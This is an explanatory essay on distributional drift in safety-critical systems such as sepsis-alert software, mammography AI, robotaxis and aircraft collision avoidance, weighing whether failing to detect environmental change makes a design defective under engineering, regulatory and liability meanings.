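# Distributional drift in safety-critical systems: defective design and safety standards

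## How operating environments change and what "defect" can mean

Distributional drift is a change over time in a system's operating conditions or data, away from those for which engineers designed, trained or tested it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% over the same period, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients.

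It is hard to say what, if anything, was wrong with the program. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the alerts may well have been right. They may still have been of little use, since many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection and COVID-19 is viral. One can argue that the designers should have given the program a way to detect that its patients had changed, that hospitals were responsible for monitoring the alerts (the view Wong and colleagues lean towards), or that nobody was at fault because the cause was a pandemic.

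The question of what counts as a defect also arises for systems with no learned parts. Engineers design a spillway for a certain flood, a bridge for lorries of a certain weight and a pacemaker for a certain level of radio noise. Each design relies on assumptions about the operating environment, which is everything outside the system that affects its safety, including weather, traffic, patients, users, connected equipment, radio signals and loads. Then rainfall changes, lorries get heavier and new transmitters go up. If the system fails as a result, the failure may be classed as a design defect, poor upkeep, an operating error or bad luck, and the classification affects who has to fix the product and who pays for the harm.

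### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe such changes in terms of the inputs to a system, x (a camera image, a set of vital signs), and the outcome it has to get right, y (whether a pedestrian is there, whether the patient has sepsis). p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", is how likely each outcome is for a given input.

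In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The same kind of shift occurs when rain or fog is heavier than the maximum the designers assumed, whether or not the system uses machine learning.

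Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the features associated with each outcome, p(x|y), stay the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but has the same symptoms at both.

In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes, so the same input now means something else. When physicians replaced the Sepsis-2 definition with Sepsis-3 in 2016, they moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so an identical chart could count as sepsis under one definition and not the other. An older, purely mechanical example is the barometric altimeter, which converts air pressure into height. When an aircraft flies into a region of low pressure, the same outside pressure corresponds to a lower height than before,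 so the altimeter reads too high until the pilot resets it. Pilots have a procedure for this and do not regard it as a defect in the altimeter.

Sources use these terms inconsistently. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as a synonym for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as synonyms for label shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines label shift as a change in the labels while the inputs keep their distribution. Under the definitions above, that is concept shift, because if p(y) changes while p(x) stays fixed, p(y|x) must also change. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how people monitor medical devices that use AI, treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as the same phenomenon.

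Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several of these quantities usually change together. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) give COVID-19 vaccination as an example in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a consensus paper from a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. Vaccination made the disease rarer, which changes p(y), and weakened the link between infection and death, which changes p(y|x).

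Classifying a change correctly matters because different kinds of change need different remedies. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, tested a commercial breast-screening AI on past mammograms. They found that a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment roughly tripled the share of women whom the AI would have recalled for further tests, although the AI itself had not changed. Rotalinti and colleagues classify this as covariate drift because the images changed. Butler and colleagues put changes of imaging equipment in a fourth class, in which p(y) stays the same but p(x|y) changes, so the same tumour produces a different image. They also describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there are different. Reweighting the data, a standard statistical correction, barely helps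 because the measurements need to be calibrated. In the mammography study, using a separate decision threshold for each software version solved the problem.

### Label shift in numbers

Label shift is the easiest of the three to work through by hand, and it shows how far a product's usefulness can fall while the product stays exactly as it was. Take a diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of the people who are not). What a doctor wants to know is the positive predictive value, the chance that a patient with a positive result is really ill. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

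positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that 10% of patients are ill. Out of 1,000 patients, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so a positive result is right half the time (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%). If prevalence falls to 2%, the test flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, and the positive predictive value drops to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 15.5%. The device has not changed, and every unit still meets its specification of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

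The number of alerts, meanwhile, has fallen from 180 to 116 per 1,000 patients. Anyone who watched only the alert count would conclude that things had improved. This problem would have been harder to spot than the one in Michigan, which nurses noticed because the alerts multiplied.

Real devices behave in the same way. *AETHER*, a paper on a smartphone system that checks the blood supply of transplanted tissue, reports a positive predictive value of 0.71 in a study group where 24% of cases had a compromised supply. It projects that this value would fall to about 0.29 in a ward where 5% of cases have a compromised supply.

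The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but often they change somewhat. A clinic with fewer ill patients also tends to see milder disease, which is harder to detect. In a simulation in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, lower prevalence came with lower sensitivity and higher specificity, and each varied by 30%. In practice, therefore, a fall in prevalence is rarely pure label shift.

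One might think that a test is not defective merely because its predictive value varies with prevalence. The FDA seems to have taken that view of COVID-19 antigen tests in November 2020. *COVID antigen tests carry false positive risk* (Oakes, 2020) reports that the agency wrote to laboratory staff and health care providers to remind them of this variation, leaving them to account for it when reading results. The agency could not rely on such a reminder for a device that acts on its own output, because no clinician reads the result first.

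### Four ways in which a system and its environment part

The formulas describe what has changed in the data but not how the change came about, which usually matters more when assigning blame.

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest five to ten years as a reference point for slow drift. One cause they mention is the ageing of bulbs in the light boxes that clinics use to test eyesight, which changes the measurements as the bulbs dim. The damage from slow drift can be modest. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. One more missed case in 11 matters to the patient concerned, but ward staff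 would have trouble noticing the change.

A sudden change happens within days or weeks. It can come from a large event, such as COVID-19, or a smaller one, such as the mammography upgrade or a new clinical guideline. Because a sudden change has a date, an investigator can compare the periods before and after it.

A product's operating environment can change because someone moves the product. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that an owner imports to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. Similarly, a medical model built from hospital admissions may misestimate risks in a family doctor's practice, where patients come at an earlier stage of disease. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* found that models transferred from academic to community hospitals but not the other way. Even careful testing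 on local records may miss such differences. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When they then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they still found a shift that required a new threshold.

The remaining possibility is that the environment has not changed and the system has not been moved to a new one. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and that several had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix. Freeway roadworks existed long before robotaxis, so this sort of condition was in the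 environment from the start and the design failed to provide for it.

In public debate, people often call all four of these "drift" or "the unexpected", and specialists are not much more careful. Rotalinti and colleagues use "drift" both for changes over time and for moves to a new place. The distinction matters because a maker can reasonably argue that the world changed in the case of COVID-19 but not in the case of roadworks, and in the case of the imported car, the importer is the first person to ask.

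### What designers assume, and how they state it

A design assumption is a statement about the environment or the users that must be true for the safety analysis to hold. It may be a number, such as the heaviest rain in which a sensor has to work, or something nobody thought to write down. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that uses Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit.

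Engineers of automated systems record many of these assumptions in an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work safely. The idea comes from the car industry, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted it for aircraft systems with machine-learned parts. A typical ODD lists kinds of road or airspace, weather, times of day and speeds. Any condition outside the ODD is out-of-domain, whether it is new in the world or the designers left it out.

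It is easy to leave conditions out of an ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can often give the range of a single quantity, such as altitude, but struggle to describe how quantities depend on one another, such as how a safe landing speed varies with weather and visibility. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions, and a model can learn from examples instead. A complete ODD is therefore hardest to write for the systems that most need one.

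A system can also fail under conditions inside its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of traffic signs. For a vehicle developed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the vehicle may misread the sign because it appears in only a few training images. It is unclear from news reports of the Waymo recall whether freeway roadworks were outside the ODD or inside it but poorly covered by training. In the first case, the developers' stated domain omitted conditions the vehicle would meet, whereas in the second, the system failed under conditions it was supposed to handle.

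A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a system's inputs, outputs or conditions are still acceptable. Dario and colleagues, who work with an aircraft that finds the runway by camera, distinguish three kinds of check: comparing the flight conditions with the ODD, looking for images unlike those in the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection), and looking for signs that the model is about to be wrong, whatever the image looks like. These checks can give different results because a model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Each kind of detector also has its own statistical limits.

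A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its premises include the design assumptions, so drift can invalidate the safety case by making one of them false, even if nobody changes the product. Hodge and colleagues therefore conclude that developers must maintain the safety case throughout the system's working life, and that the system should log any violation that would invalidate it.

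Safety engineers also divide their field by the source of the danger. Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctions of electrical, electronic and software systems. If the radar in an emergency braking system fails because a solder joint has cracked, that is a functional-safety problem, and for cars the relevant standard is ISO 26262. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. If the radar works but its software discards the echo of a stopped lorry as if it came from a road sign, the car hits the lorry even though nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger and sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

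Most drift falls on the SOTIF side, because the hardware and software still work as they did before. But the boundary is not sharp. For example, a sensor mounting that comes loose over the years is a malfunction, and the blurred or shaking images it causes are also a covariate shift.

### Three meanings of "defect"

Engineers usually call something a defect when it departs from its specification, such as a weld with a crack in it or a sensor outside its tolerance. By this definition, drift almost never produces a defect. The diagnostic test with 90% sensitivity and specificity meets its specification at a prevalence of 2% just as it does at 10%. But a product can match a bad specification perfectly, and most arguments about drift are about whether the specification was good enough.

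Regulators use "defect" for an unsafe condition that calls for corrective action. Under US vehicle law, a safety-related defect is one that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and the maker must recall the product. The Waymo recall shows how much this can differ from engineers' usage, since no part had to be broken. A company spokesperson called the trouble with construction zones "an area of improvement", while the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, listed every recalled vehicle as affected, according to ABC13 Houston. In late November 2026 Waymo recalled its vehicles again, 4,488 of them, because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such a recall is meant to remove a risk, and it requires neither an injury nor a finding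 that somebody was careless.

Product liability law determines whether a product's maker must pay for an injury that has already happened. Under this law, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires, and a design defect is a fault in the design that every unit shares. The required level of safety depends on the jurisdiction and its legal tests, some of which are based on what consumers may expect and others on whether a safer design was available.

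The same event can thus be a defect in one sense and not in another. A robotaxi that drives into roadworks may conform to its specification and still be subject to recall, without the case ever reaching a court. People who disagree about whether a missed change makes a design defective sometimes agree about the facts but use the word "defective" in different senses.

### Where the positions part

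Disagreement remains even when "defect" is clearly defined. Some hold that a safety-critical design is defective if it cannot detect changes in its environment. Others would judge a design only by what its makers could have known at release, and still others treat later changes as a maintenance issue. They differ on whether the change was foreseeable, whether anyone could have detected it in time, and who controlled the product after release.

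Whether a change is foreseeable depends heavily on how one describes it. A designer of sepsis software in 2015 could not have predicted COVID-19, but could have predicted that a hospital's mix of patients would one day change sharply. Rotalinti and colleagues acknowledge that changes in a population can be hard to forecast, citing the pandemic, but still describe drift as something that makers should expect and manage. Data alone cannot settle how general a forecast has to be before it creates a duty.

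Detection matters even when nobody can predict a change, because a system might still respond to it. Michigan's staff detected theirs within four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. But in the worked example, the alert count moves in the wrong direction, and the fall in predictive value becomes visible only when someone compares the alerts with final diagnoses, which may be late or missing. Rotalinti and colleagues list reliable detection under those conditions as an unsolved problem. If no workable monitor could have detected a change, it is hard to call the lack of one a design fault.

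Published views on control conflict. Wong and colleagues describe the rapid assessment and disabling of AI alerts as a responsibility of health systems. Rotalinti and colleagues read emerging regulatory guidance as placing the main responsibility for monitoring and managing drift on the manufacturer. The mammography upgrade fits neither view well, because the change came through the X-ray equipment and the AI's maker may not have known about it. Control is much easier to assign at the extremes. Waymo runs its own robotaxis and can change their software from one day to the next, whereas the firm that built a bridge in 1965 may no longer exist, and the bridge's current owner decides which lorries may cross it.

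## The case that failing to notice change is a design defect

The most demanding of these views holds that a safety-critical product is badly designed if it can neither withstand a change in its operating environment nor alert anyone to it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every safety analysis rests on design assumptions.
2. Operating environments change, and engineers know that they do.
3. A designer can therefore foresee that some assumption will fail during the product's life, even without being able to say which one.
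4. A product that neither tolerates such a failure nor reports it lacks a safety function that its designer had reason to include.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), the engineer Nancy Leveson lists changes in the environment among the ordinary causes of accidents, alongside controls that wear out and operators who stop behaving as the designers expected. Critics are more likely to attack the third step, because "something will change" is true of every product and gives a designer no idea what to build. A defender of the argument must therefore get from that general forecast to particular safety functions, and Leveson's paper offers a way to do so.

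### Assumption-based leading indicators

A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies have mostly looked for general ones, such as a maintenance backlog or a rise in small leaks, and Leveson thinks decades of this work have achieved little. The Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and none of them helped predict it. Leveson proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind the particular system instead.

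Her main example is TCAS II, a collision-avoidance device that most commercial aircraft carry. It reads the transponder signals of nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers first record each assumption next to the requirement that depends on it. TCAS had to work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers chose that figure because they assumed traffic might reach it by 1990 and would not exceed it over the next 20 years. Writing down an assumption like this gives it something close to an expiry date, and many of the calculations inside TCAS depend on it.

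The engineers then decide whether the assumption could fail within the system's lifetime. Leveson uses only two categories, possible and impossible. A meteorite hitting an aircraft is implausible enough to count as impossible, whereas denser traffic is clearly possible. She leaves out how likely the failure is because such estimates have a poor record. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, the estimate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

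Designers rank the assumptions that could fail by the severity of the hazard that would follow. The assumption that traffic will stay within what TCAS can handle ranks near the top, because too much traffic could contribute to a near mid-air collision. The designers then decide how and when to check each assumption. An aviation authority might, for instance, count the aircraft in its busiest airspace once a year. Some changes can be foreseen, such as a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and Leveson would have the designers name these as "signposts" that trigger a new safety analysis.

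Finally, the organisation has to agree on a response beforehand and make someone responsible for it. For example, if traffic exceeds the assumed density, engineers recompute the safety parameters. Leveson wants the response settled early because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away, and she suggests that the responsibility may need to lie outside the project's management.

This partly answers the objection to the third step. The designers only have to notice that they relied on traffic staying within 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile and arrange for someone to monitor it. Nobody has to predict that traffic will exceed that figure.

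The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what can happen when nobody checks whether a safety system's assumptions still hold. One crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and from the ground. The safety arrangements assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS in a conflict, and that airlines would train them to do so. But the Swiss control centre had used only one controller at night for some time, and the airline had long failed to provide the training. Whether pilots had disobeyed TCAS before is unknown, because nobody had checked. Leveson argues that these broken assumptions could have served as warnings.

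But Überlingen is an awkward example for proving a *design* defect. The assumptions that failed were about staffing, training and habits, and no cockpit device could have monitored an airline's training programme. At most, the designers were obliged to write down their assumptions and state who should check them.

The lists seem manageable. Leveson documented the assumptions of TCAS II while taking part in its certification, without unreasonable effort, although she calls this anecdotal. Researchers who applied a related method to a drinking-water plant found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and its managers and staff thought 14 important enough to adopt. This is decent evidence that the method finds warning signs people had missed, but not that plants using it have fewer accidents.

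### Koopman's redefinition of safety

In Leveson's scheme, people do much of the checking. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) considers systems with no attentive human operator. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen teaches law at the University of Miami.

They start from the usual definition of a safety case, which covers a given application in a given environment. That limit did little harm while a human kept the system inside it, as a pilot does by avoiding extreme weather. Without the human, that job falls to the machine by default. They therefore consider a vehicle unsafe if it drives well within its ODD but cannot detect that it has left, and they argue that the definition of safety has to include enforcing the limits. The vehicle should refuse a trip that lies outside its ODD. It also needs an acceptable response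 when conditions push it out midway, for example when heavy rain falls on a day forecast to be sunny. They see a lack of such enforcement in the crashes that led to the US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot.

Koopman and Widen's other reason is that dangerous situations on public roads may have a "heavy tail" of many different hazards, each very rare. Testing before release cannot find them all. ISO 21448 allows for later improvement but still presumes that the risk is reasonable on the day of release. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to what Koopman and Widen want because it requires makers to track safety performance indicators in the field. They would delete "given environment" from the definition of a safety case and define safety engineering as work that continues throughout a product's life.

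They admit that recognising the limit is harder than responding to it. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the vehicle may not classify a construction worker in yellow as a person, and then nothing prompts it to slow down. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that every computer driver will at some point encounter something it cannot handle, and that this is not necessarily dangerous but becomes so when the vehicle carries on as though it could.

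Hodge and colleagues reach a similar position by considering what a safety case must contain. In their view, it needs evidence that the developers built the system properly and that the system will keep operating safely as its environment changes. A safety case can therefore be incomplete even if every statement in it was true on the day of release. In practice, developers need monitors that test the design assumptions during service, and an update strategy that states what happens immediately after an alert, how staff assess it and how they fix the cause. The monitors have to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a robot's warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot.

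*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a monitor of this kind for automated valet parking. The monitor combines measurements of conditions such as light, rain and fog with what the developers know about the model and its data to continuously estimate how much the car can rely on its object detector.

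This work provides a standard for calling a *specification* inadequate, but it does not establish a defect in the legal sense. Leveson writes about managing risk, and Koopman and Widen explicitly leave legal terminology for another paper.

### The monitor has assumptions too

One objection is that the duty never ends. If a product needs a monitor because its assumptions may fail, the monitor needs a second monitor for the same reason, and so on. Hodge and colleagues partly concede this. They want redundant techniques to watch the detectors, and they expect developers to retrain the detectors as well as the model when the environment shifts.

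Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way to stop the regress. They started from a problem at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

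Suppose that the complex system fails on a given demand with probability p(A), and that the simple one has a probability p(B) of containing any fault that could ever make it fail. The reactor is unprotected only if both fail at once. The simple system can fail only if it contains a fault, and the presence of a fault does not depend on which demand happens to arrive. So:

probability that both fail ≤ p(A) × p(B)

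If each number is one in 1,000, the combined figure is at most one in a million. Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two complex systems in this way, because a situation that makes one fail is more likely than average to make the other fail. The same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a complex system. The regress then ends after one step, with a monitor simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically.

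Littlewood and Rushby point out two gaps in this reply. The first is that the monitor may share a sensor with the system it watches, so a bad sensor would make both fail. They add a separate term to the formula for such failures. The second and larger gap is that a "perfect" monitor only checks its chosen property without error, and that property may still be a poor guide to the danger.

In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. Software checked the data arriving over one of the aircraft's shared data lines and treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the line had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the software reset the line, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. The software had worked exactly as its designers specified, so a mathematical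 proof that its code met the specification would not have helped.

The reply therefore addresses faults in how the monitor is built, but not errors in its assumptions about its environment, which are the errors that drift causes. It also does not apply to many machine-learned systems. A rain gauge with a threshold may be simple enough to verify, but many out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are themselves trained models.

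Leveson's own answer is more modest and, on the whole, more convincing. The organisation reviews its indicators periodically, and after an accident that none of them signalled, it finds out why and corrects the process that missed the assumption. She does not claim that any list of checks is complete. Where a routine procedure already enforces a safety rule, an occasional check that people are following the procedure may be enough. The regress ends in a human review, much as financial controls end in an audit. The drawback is that the organisation may discover an unrecorded assumption only after someone has been hurt.

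The defensible duty is narrower than the four-step argument suggests. A maker has very little defence if it recorded an assumption, knew that people could die if the assumption failed, and attached no check. It is much harder to call a design defective for lacking a check on an assumption that a competent team missed despite looking carefully.

### When stopping is the hazard

Another objection is that a system that stops whenever it is unsure can itself be dangerous. Koopman and Widen supply much of the evidence themselves. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Some robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, and then blocked the way. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, but delayed fire engines are an obvious risk.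 In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a group of robotaxis stopped on a street unconnected with the event.

One change in the environment can stop a whole fleet of automated vehicles, as happened when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, whereas human drivers rarely all become confused at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman's calculation that if 98% of vehicles cope, 20 in a fleet of 1,000 are still in trouble.

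Many stops are also unnecessary, because unfamiliar conditions are often harmless. Hodge and colleagues cite a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling can make its model highly uncertain, although the colour has no bearing on whether the robot will hit anything. Too many such false alarms slow a system down and lead its operators to distrust it.

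*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers three measures of the trade-off: a monitor's safety gain is the hazard it removes, its residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and its availability cost is the useful service lost compared with running the system unmonitored. Availability matters a great deal for a system like the runway finder that Dario and colleagues work with, because an aircraft on final approach cannot stop and wait for a clearer picture.

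Koopman and Widen reply that the fault lies in defining safety too narrowly, as avoiding crashes, which leaves out harms such as blocking a fire engine. They would add rules requiring a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates, and to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. These rules are sensible, but someone has to think of them, and both address problems that had already occurred in San Francisco. The designer can still foresee the next unfamiliar situation only in general terms.

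Littlewood and Rushby's analysis suggests a better reply, which is to separate detecting a problem from reacting to it. They weight the rate of false alarms by the consequences of each one, which depend on the response the designers chose. The consequences are minor if a false fuel warning sends the pilots to a checklist, but severe if an automatic reset blanks the instruments during a stall. The objection therefore applies more to crude responses than to monitoring itself, at least where a person can receive the warning. It is stronger for driverless vehicles, because remote staff can help a few cars at a time but not easily a whole fleet.

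For some systems, a monitor is the wrong remedy. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this was probably true of Flight 903, because no one could have built a much better test for a failed data line from the information available. They suggest that the designers should have considered a fault-tolerant data line or additional checks on the data it carried. Under the four-step argument, a design may either tolerate a failed assumption or report it, so the absence of a monitor does not by itself show that a design is defective.

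## The case for judging a design by what was known at release

Many engineers, manufacturers and defence lawyers would judge a design as of its release. They see a design as a set of decisions made with the knowledge available at the time, so if those decisions were sound, a later change in the operating environment cannot make the design bad. The change may still make the product dangerous, and somebody may have to act on it.

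Much of US law uses the same reference date. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, the question is whether a product had a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", as the textbook on Open Casebook explains. Claimants who challenge a design must usually show that a safer alternative was available at that time, according to the law review article *Restatement Third, Torts*. In Europe, CLEPA, which represents car-parts suppliers, supports an exemption for makers who met the state of the art when they delivered the product, in its *Review of Product Liability Directive 85/374/EEC (PLD)* (2019).

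### Tests need a fixed reference

Verification means checking a product against its specification, for example by testing whether an emergency brake stops a car from 50 km/h within a given distance on a wet road. Testers cannot verify a requirement that the brake work "whatever happens", because no result would count as a pass.

Functional-safety engineers rely on a fixed standard when they classify faults. Random hardware faults, such as a worn-out capacitor, appear at unpredictable times, and engineers estimate their rate. Systematic faults, such as a wrong line of code, are in every unit from the start, and only a change to the design or the process removes them. To find a systematic fault, an engineer has to compare the product with what it should have been, and can never finish doing so if that standard can change after release.

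Statistical testing has the same limitation. Suppose a maker wants to show that a system fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. If it failed on exactly one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trips in a row without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 trips without a failure support the maker's claim with 95% confidence, but only if they are a random sample of the trips the system will make in service.

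Now suppose that the system never fails in dry weather but fails on 2% of trips in heavy rain. If 2% of trips involve heavy rain, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, well within the limit. If the climate changes and the share of trips in heavy rain rises to 10%, the failure rate becomes 0.002, twice the limit. The system has not changed, and the original result is still true of the conditions it covered. A bigger random sample before release would only have measured the old mix of weather more precisely.

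This is a good argument against a vague duty to cope with change, but a weaker one against specific duties. The maker could have tested rainy trips separately and worked out how many the target allows, which here is 5% of all trips. A tester could then check before release that the system meets a requirement such as "Warn the operator when more than 5% of trips involve heavy rain." Verification needs stated conditions, but these can differ from the conditions at release. In Leveson's TCAS example, the traffic density was a forecast, but it still gave designers a fixed number to work with.

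### Hindsight bias

Anyone who judges a missed change after an accident already knows that the change happened. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who know an event happened overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how this bias affects findings of negligence, using 76 Stanford undergraduates and an invented case about a drawbridge in Duluth.

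The city had to decide whether to employ a bridge operator through the winter, when no boats ran. The operator would watch the weather and raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood, so the precaution in dispute was in effect a human runtime monitor. It would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million in damage. A common test in US negligence law requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The operator was therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

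Every student saw slides and heard a recording of about half an hour. For 25 students it was a planning hearing held before the city had decided, and for the other 51 it was a trial. Six witnesses gave practically identical evidence in both versions, including that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge. In the trial version, the city had hired nobody, an unexpectedly warm March had thawed the river, and a loose barge had jammed under the bridge and caused a flood that damaged a bakery. The students who heard the trial were instructed to consider only the information available when the city made its decision.

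In the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator, while in the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not doing so. The judge warned some of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 14 of the 25 students who heard the warning found the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not hear it.

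A designer who leaves out a monitor for reasons that most people would accept beforehand may thus face jurors who mostly call the omission careless. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their experiment has limits. The students decided alone instead of deliberating as juries do, and nobody told them that the claimant bears the burden of proof. People may also underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case the planning group made the mistake. It may also be possible to reduce the bias, as *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from an instruction to jurors.

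Some of the shift may not be an error. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome reveals about its earlier probability. Suppose that Duluth's experts had split evenly between a yearly flood risk of 2% and one of 14%. The average is 8%, which is below the threshold, so the city does not spend the money. A flood in the first winter is seven times as likely if the higher figure is right, so it moves the odds to 7 to 1 in favour of that figure and raises the average to 12.5%. A perfectly rational juror would now put the risk above the threshold. The city may still have been reasonable to rely on 8%, but the flood is some evidence that it gave the lower estimate too much weight.

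Hindsight bias is a strong reason to distrust a jury's sense that a change was obvious, but a weaker reason to excuse designers from planning for change. An honest designer could make a better defense with a dated list of assumptions and the reasons for each decision, much like the one Leveson recommends, than by asking the court to disregard the accident.

### Whether useful products stay on the market

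Industry objects to open-ended responsibility mainly because nobody can price it. Many submissions on the European Union's recent overhaul of its product liability directive raised this objection. MedTech Europe's *Product Liability rules and the Medical Technology Sector* (2022) defends two exemptions, one for defects that nobody could have foreseen with the knowledge of the time and one for defects that probably arose after sale. The association argues that without them, manufacturers risk paying for "matters genuinely outside their control". It also wants to keep the rule that liability ends ten years after sale, because a longer period would make new devices harder to insure.

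Insurance Europe's *Key messages on the European Commission’s proposal for a revision* also warns that producers would carry liability for a very long time, especially if a software update could restart the liability period. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce's response to the national bill, objects that covering updates and self-learning functions makes manufacturers responsible for a product throughout its life. It says small firms that build on other companies' software will suffer most. BusinessEurope's *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023) predicts that companies will spend money on premiums and legal fees instead of innovation, leading to higher prices and fewer products.

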